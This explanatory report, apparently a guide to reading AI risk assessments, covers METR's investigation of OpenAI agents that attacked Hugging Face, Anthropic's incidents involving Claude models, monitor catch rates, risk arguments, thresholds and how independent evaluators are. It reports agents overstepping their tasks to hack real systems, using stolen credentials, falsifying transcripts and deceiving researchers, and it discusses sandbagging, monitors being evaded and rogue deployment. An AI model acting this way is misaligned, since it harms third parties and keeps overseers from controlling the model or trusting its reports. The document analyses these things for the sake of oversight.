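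The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

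Many agents also helped others even when this hurt their own chances of success. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the rest of the group cheat. Agents sometimes pressured one another into this, arguing that an agent already likely to fail had little to lose.

At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. METR saw only small, obvious tests of this method, though it could have missed subtler uses. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting around automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

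### How far to trust the investigation

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation did not examine either of these, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

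Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. Sol made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. METR reports that Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first analysis agent had overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

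METR did not catch Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Sol had also taken part in the attack. LessWrong commenters on the report objected that this method would fail completely if models were covering for one another.

The main events don't depend on Sol's judgement. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, cited by The Decoder. Claims that something was rare, such as the finding that agents hardly ever thought about deceiving people, are less certain because they rely on automated searches of transcripts that nobody could read in full.

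### Does the attack change the pattern?

The agents were trying to pass tasks, many of them impossible, which fits the earlier pattern. They sought access well beyond what a single task required, and in the analysis of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. However, METR's investigation did not show them seeking long-term power for its own sake.

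The agents' methods differed more from the earlier cases. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another cooperated for days, divided up the work and passed unfinished projects to successors. They also falsified parts of their transcripts, whereas METR had found no effective tampering with transcripts in the 44 earlier cases. Agents that were only trying to get a passing score still broke into another company's systems, so the absence of power-seeking is less reassuring than it was in May.

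Anthropic (2026) reported four incidents that fit the pattern more closely. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up left it connected, and it attacked real systems. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide evidence.

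### Turning an incident back into a test

Anthropic at first described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

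Repeated runs also made one case look less reassuring. An internal research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually continued, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Staged tests and incidents are most useful together when an incident shows developers what to test. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. After the incidents, it built one. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The incidents could not provide these rates or a comparison between models. But like other staged tests, the new one may not show how models would act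 on real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### What a list of incidents can't give

A list of incidents doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because that requires a count of all the occasions on which they could have. Anthropic's figures show how much the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 24,000. After a fourth incident, involving one run, came to light, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which makes seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in four out of five runs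 in the replica of its incident. The first two rates are low mainly because few of the transcripts involved the conditions that led to the attacks.

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that would be one moderate alert per 20,000. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's attempts to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate of real problems should be lower, unless the monitor missed a lot of them. OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour people notice, but we can infer little from it about misbehaviour they don't notice.

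A developer can miss an incident even when it is looking for one. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

Developers also decide what to make public. All 21 system-card cases in METR's collection come from Anthropic, and no public case comes from Google or Meta. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, or Anthropic may look harder and publish more, and we can't tell which from the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to share. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an alternative from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where formal systems collect data on near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators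 study both single cases and overall trends.

### Better behaviour or better concealment?

If the number of known incidents falls, agents may be behaving better or hiding their misbehaviour better. METR raised this problem when it said it might be more worried if a future model had far fewer visible faults.

Suppose a company finds 40 incidents per million runs one year and ten the next. If its monitors catch 80% of incidents in both years, the true number has fallen from 50 to about 12, but if the catch rate drops to 20% in the second year, the true number is still 50. A company can estimate the catch rate by planting known examples of misbehaviour among the runs and counting how many the monitors flag. This estimate may be too high, because a model may hide its actions in ways the planted examples don't cover. When Anthropic tested its new monitors of stated reasoning on the real incidents,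 they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

Researchers can also investigate why a model did what it did, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls *model forensics*. A simple block should be enough to stop a model that took a destructive action out of confusion, but a model that meant to subvert its instructions will look for a way around the block. With Mythos 5, Anthropic also asked follow-up questions, and found the model more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answers. Readings of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

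These methods can show that a model's explanation is unreliable, but not how the model came to behave as it did. METR therefore proposes that deeper inquiries ideally include retraining models without parts of their training data to see whether the behaviour changes. If training had penalised only the misbehaviour that monitors caught, a fall in incidents would be suspicious. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred.

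## How does a report get from its evidence to a verdict on risk?

Getting from evidence such as a time horizon, a deception rate and a list of incidents to a verdict such as "very low risk" takes an argument, and readers can check its premises one at a time. If a premise is weak, the verdict may still be true, but readers need another reason to accept it.

### Three ways to argue that a risk is low

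Developers argue that a model can't cause a given harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that safeguards would stop it. Most reports combine these claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it fails as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Failures on tasks easier than the harm itself, after full elicitation | The model passes the tests, and harder ones take time and money to build |
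| The model isn't inclined to | Good behaviour in situations that the model takes to be real | The model recognises tests, or misbehaves too rarely for testers to see it |
| Safeguards would stop it | The share of activity that monitors cover, and how much they catch there | The model learns where the monitors are and what they miss |

Inability is the easiest to argue because it requires no knowledge of the model's inclinations. A model that often fails at hour-long programming tasks could hardly run a secret operation for months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats this argument as temporary in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects a developer's first case that the risk of sabotage is low to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As that risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably have to add evidence about the model's inclinations,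 about monitoring, and about limits on what the model can access.

The argument from safeguards often depends on the model making more than one attempt. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that a model doing harm inside the company would probably try many times, that many of the attempts would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. If monitors cover 10% of an agent's work and catch everything there, they have a 10% chance of catching a single attempt but an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. The 10% is realistic for early 2026, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly all use. The 88% holds only if the model doesn't know which work the monitors cover. Catching a later attempt also wouldn't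 undo permanent damage from the first, so Anthropic argued separately about irreversible harm.

A developer can also avoid most of this work by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model's capabilities do not go beyond those of the company's most capable model. Any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to such a verdict. The verdict also covers only ability, and a less capable model may be more inclined to deceive.

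### Means, motive and opportunity

METR built its *Frontier Risk Report* around the same questions, which it called means, motive and opportunity. METR asked whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. An agent would need all three, so strong evidence that any one was missing would have been enough to reassure METR.

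METR assessed means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and information from the companies about how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On MirrorCode, for example, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

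METR judged motive mainly from the incidents it had collected, in which agents overreached to finish tasks but not to gain long-term power. It also considered the incentives that the companies' training created.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Real monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and METR's red-teaming confirmed that they had weaknesses. But the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which monitors could read. METR based this conclusion about the models on information about their design, their scores on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

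METR's two conclusions follow from different parts of this evidence. Starting a small rogue deployment takes engineering skill, a willingness to overstep limits and a gap in the monitoring, all of which METR found plausible. Making the deployment highly robust also requires the agent to keep it going while the company searches for it or tries to shut it down. METR concluded that agents did not have the means to do this because they lacked the necessary stealth and strategic judgement.

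The reassuring half of the verdict thus depends on what the AIs are unable to do, and METR did not expect it to hold for long. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

The alarming half of the verdict depends on the word "plausibly", and METR gave no probability for it. Motive is the weakest premise behind it, because a rogue deployment is a much bigger step than the misdeeds METR had seen.

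The attack on Hugging Face four months later supports the alarming half, since agents ran a large unauthorised operation for days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. It is weak evidence for or against the reassuring half, because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than survive a shutdown.

### From the 2025 pilot to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's arguments show how quickly a model's inability to carry out sabotage can stop being the main reason for a verdict. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or hiding backdoors in code. It made three claims that applied to every route.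 First, Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Second, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. Third, it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed with the verdict but thought the claim about hidden reasoning was too strong. Sabotaging an experiment without leaving evidence may be complex, but noticing a test and behaving well may be simple enough for a model to do without writing down its reasoning. Training could teach a model to do this if it penalised the model for stating bad intentions.

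METR therefore asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public version could not have found this error, because it concerned training that only Anthropic could examine. Over the review, METR's list of issues shrank from six significant and 17 minor to three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic addressed many of them.

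In February 2026, Anthropic could no longer base its risk argument for Claude Opus 4.6 first on the model being weak at long tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic still called the risk "very low but not negligible", but now began its argument with the model's goals. METR graded the four main claims in the 3 March version of Anthropic's report.

| Anthropic's claim about Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
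|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce consistent dangerous goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| It can't reason secretly or plan well enough to do ambitious harm under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

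METR's "uncertain" in the third row is only one of four grades, but it matters more than that suggests, because finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the tests would have revealed them. METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected their behaviour. METR also knew of milder misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed more. For instance, METR found cheating in 19 runs when it measured Opus 4.6's time horizon, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it searched the two sets of runs differently.

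On the fourth claim, METR objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR also had preliminary results indicating that Opus 4.5 could sometimes competently evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off, and it expected the same of Opus 4.6.

METR accepted the overall verdict anyway. It was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

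Major incidents also appear in the record only if someone notices them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of a member of the US Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) points out that the earliest attack on real systems that Anthropic had disclosed by then took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These attacks came after METR's review and don't show that it missed anything about Opus 4.6, but they do show that a few weeks without a known major incident are weak evidence.

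### The survey behind the verdict on automated research

METR accepted the verdict in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* that the risk from automated research was very low, but it did not accept the argument for that verdict. Anthropic's central premise was that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in key fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields and listed five kinds of evidence.

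| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved about 21 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, above the "rule-out" score of 0.6 |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold |

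The designer of the second set of tasks had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so Anthropic could no longer use this test to rule out equivalence, though the score didn't prove it either. Because the first set of tasks was also nearly saturated, the survey became the main support for the verdict.

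Anthropic asked staff whether, within three months and with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the answers, including that the most reassuring option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

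At first, three of the 16 called such a replacement likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five because their answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought people might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of these conversations, but they gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

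The survey's wording also leaned towards the reassuring answer. Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule the next risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It considered two other issues significant. The answer options were coarse, and METR's trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

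Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic considered only full automation. METR gave an example of a dangerous speed-up in which AI writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results, but people still choose the direction of research. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, instead of assuming it.

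METR based its conclusion that the risk was very low partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any relevant field. Anthropic had also sent METR private information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

METR published two versions of this review. The second lists two fewer issues, but the evidence had not improved and METR's main objections stayed the same. The significant issue it drops is that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The minor one is that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when it described the scaffolding improvements in the question. METR removed both because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version.

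### When the claims depend on one another

By August 2026, Anthropic had turned its misalignment argument into something close to a formula. *Misalignment* here means that a model acts on aims or reasoning that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unacceptable. The formula covers the harm that misalignment could do through eight pathways, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains its parts. For each kind of misalignment:

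risk = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't stop

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. The known kind certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it causes little catastrophic harm and that safeguards would probably stop any it does cause. Anthropic considers unknown, widespread misalignment very unlikely, but is only somewhat confident that safeguards would stop the harm if it did exist.

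Multiplying small numbers gives a very small number, but the factors aren't independent. Most of them depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to detect and limit misbehaviour. Without that claim, not having seen a kind of misalignment gives Anthropic little reason to think it doesn't exist.

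Suppose a model without covert capabilities has a 1% chance of widespread misalignment, and safeguards would stop half the harm. The chance of unstopped harm is then 0.5%. If the model does have covert capabilities, suppose the chance of misalignment is 20% and safeguards would stop nothing, so the chance of unstopped harm is 20%. With a 5% chance that the model has covert capabilities, the overall chance of unstopped harm is about 1.5%. This is three times the 0.5% for a model without them, and most of it comes from the unlikely case that the model has them.

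According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first did, and says it is concerned that it may have misjudged covert capabilities. Its claims would support a rating of "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because of the uncertainty. The higher rating in August therefore reflects less confidence in the argument as well as any change in the models.

Mowshowitz accepts the first claim for now but disputes others. He argues that if Anthropic had missed widespread misalignment, its understanding of its models would already be badly wrong, and it probably wouldn't have stopped the harm. He also doubts that eight pathways can represent everything that could go wrong, since Anthropic prepared for those eight in particular. The threat model focuses on intentional harm, but Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm in the events that led to the Hugging Face attack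 was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

### A verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable horizon

METR's own verdicts deserve the same scrutiny. In June 2026 it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, even though METR had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon because the model had cheated.

METR used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. From this, it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold. That conclusion also depends on the best existing models being well short of that level, which METR doesn't state explicitly in its summary.

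This argument is reasonable when the threshold is far away. If we know that someone is about as strong as people who can lift 100 kilograms, we can say that they can't lift 300 without measuring their strength exactly. But the same evidence wouldn't tell us whether they can lift 105. As the best models approach Critical, showing that a new model is "not significantly beyond the state of the art" will no longer be enough to show that it is below the threshold.

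Both of METR's sources also have weaknesses. A model that cheats on METR's tasks may have cheated on other benchmarks too. Undetected cheating would usually make Sol look stronger than it is, so it wouldn't undermine a verdict that Sol is below the threshold. Sandbagging would undermine that verdict, because it makes a model look weaker than it is. The trend shows what to expect from a typical new model, so it is least informative about whether a new model is exceptional, which is the possibility METR needed to rule out.

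METR said it focused on capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Its verdict on Sol therefore rests on what the model is unable to do. METR had seen Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, so it could hardly have argued that the model's inclinations were always good.

### From thresholds to decisions

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a developer has said in advance will require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

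OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

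After a test produces a score, people still have to judge whether the results mean that a model has reached the threshold, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and whether to follow the advice. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one test, passing the score Anthropic had set for it, but the company's overall verdict on risk stayed "very low" because that verdict depended on a wider judgement.

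A threshold is especially hard to apply when the measurement's margin of error is larger than the distance to the threshold. Webull reports that in August, Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its AI research. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold for additional safeguards, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, though this measures something slightly different because it includes causes other than AI. The true figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3, so the estimate can't show whether the speed has doubled. This uncertainty helps explain why METR said in November that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

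Developers can also rewrite thresholds. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report defines them in more detail than before, and that the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Mowshowitz expects that a company would change or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model crossed it in a seemingly harmless way, but would probably hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it hadn't technically crossed one. On this view, thresholds are better evidence of what worries a developer than of what it will do.

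OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the second half of that prediction. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

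These findings are all about propensity, whereas High and Critical are levels of capability. The reported reasons don't include the model reaching either level. OpenAI evidently also has a standard for how a model behaves, and it gave up a major product launch to enforce it. Giving up the launch is better evidence than a written policy would be that test results affect OpenAI's decisions.

Outsiders know much less about the standard a model must meet to be released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol despite the false claims and cheating that evaluators found in them, but it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra may have behaved much worse, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the Hugging Face attack. Readers can't tell which without the test results and the required score. Cancelling the release protects only outside users. If staff kept using the model, readers would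 still need to know what its agents could do inside the company.

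## How independent are the evaluators, and what can they publish?

Outside evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but developers decide which unreleased models and internal records it sees. In return for private information, evaluators accept limits on what they can publish, and these limits vary widely between agreements.

### What evaluators get to see

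Because the developer supplies the model for testing before a release, it also chooses which version evaluators see. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records that OpenAI gave outside testers of o3 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to act on a bad result, but is a less reliable guide to what customers will use than testing a launch candidate.

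SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for two kinds of model snapshot. One is as close as possible to the released product, with its tools and safeguards. The other has no safety filters or safety training, so testing it shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. SecureBio states in its public reports which configurations it received and whether its access was too limited for any part of the assessment.

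OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and to the raw chain of thought. An API normally lets testers send requests to a model on the developer's computers and read what it writes, but not inspect its activations. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR could not have discovered by testing the model.

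METR needed no permission for its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, because anyone can download those models. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model's activations and train its safeguards away, so in one respect they have deeper access than METR had to Sol. But they learn nothing about how the company trained the model or what the company's own agents have done.

How much an evaluator can follow up depends on how much time it has. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, and more time to investigate anything odd in the runs. It sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, according to Sato, who works at METR, and published its findings six days later. Newer arrangements last longer. Transluce will spend six weeks inside OpenAI, and Apollo Research will spend four months there. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks.

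### Who pays

METR's funders include charitable foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so no developer could close it down by withdrawing support. However, developers give it large amounts of free model use, which would be expensive to replace.

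Other evaluators have different funding arrangements. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its current work there, though OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and office space. Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, and its website now also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher. AI developers could be customers for that product, so readers of an Apollo report may want to check whether it discloses any payment.

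The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, which funds it, so it doesn't rely on developers' money. It does need their cooperation to test models before release, but it can test public models without them. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asks for guarantees that companies won't log its tests. A company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test much less useful.

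### Who can change or block a report

| Arrangement | Private access | Developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final and "railfree" models, raw chain of thought | Had to approve it |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, raw chain of thought, information on internal use and monitoring | No veto, but could redact its own information or leave silently |
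| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring data | Can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
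| METR on DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025 | None | None |

OpenAI had the most control over the Sol report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the review would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

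METR had accepted the same condition for its GPT-5 report in 2025. At the time, that was the only report on METR's site that had needed a company's approval. Sato later listed what the review had removed: details of the checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on the interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI's use of its power so far is reassuring, but both reports were fairly favourable on catastrophic risk, so they don't show what would happen to a report that could stop a product launch.

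For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none could veto the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company could also leave unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its private information. This can bias an industry-wide report. Suppose five companies start and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves. The public would read only about the other four, and the industry would look safer than it is. Readers can't tell from the list of participants whether a company left.

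Anthropic has opened its offices to outside evaluators more than other developers have. It gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive material (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

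### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot OpenAI announced in November as much more restrictive than that. Transluce, one of the four groups taking part, also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

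Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

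The main restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model used only internally, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and one on testing, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example,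 if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log showing it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

METR's role is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, but only within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

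The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it counts for less as an outside check.

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay can give a company time to fix a security hole before attackers read about it, but it can also keep bad news from the public until after a release. The date of the findings therefore matters as well as the date of the report.

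### How to read a redaction statement

A redaction statement says whether a developer removed anything from a report and whether the missing material matters. Three of METR's statements from 2026 differ greatly on these points.

| Report | What METR states about redactions |
|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Apart from places marked in the text, nothing removed was important to its conclusions |
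| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | The review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Such a statement is useful only if the evaluator was free to make it, as METR was for both November reports. If an evaluator lacks that freedom, readers can't conclude anything from its silence.

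The evaluator also decides what counts as "important to our conclusions". In the *Frontier Risk Report*, companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't mark every removal. A statement that nothing important to the conclusions was removed therefore means METR thinks its verdict holds without the missing material, though readers may not have seen everything. METR's conclusions were about the four companies as a group, so the statement offers little assurance to someone who wants to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

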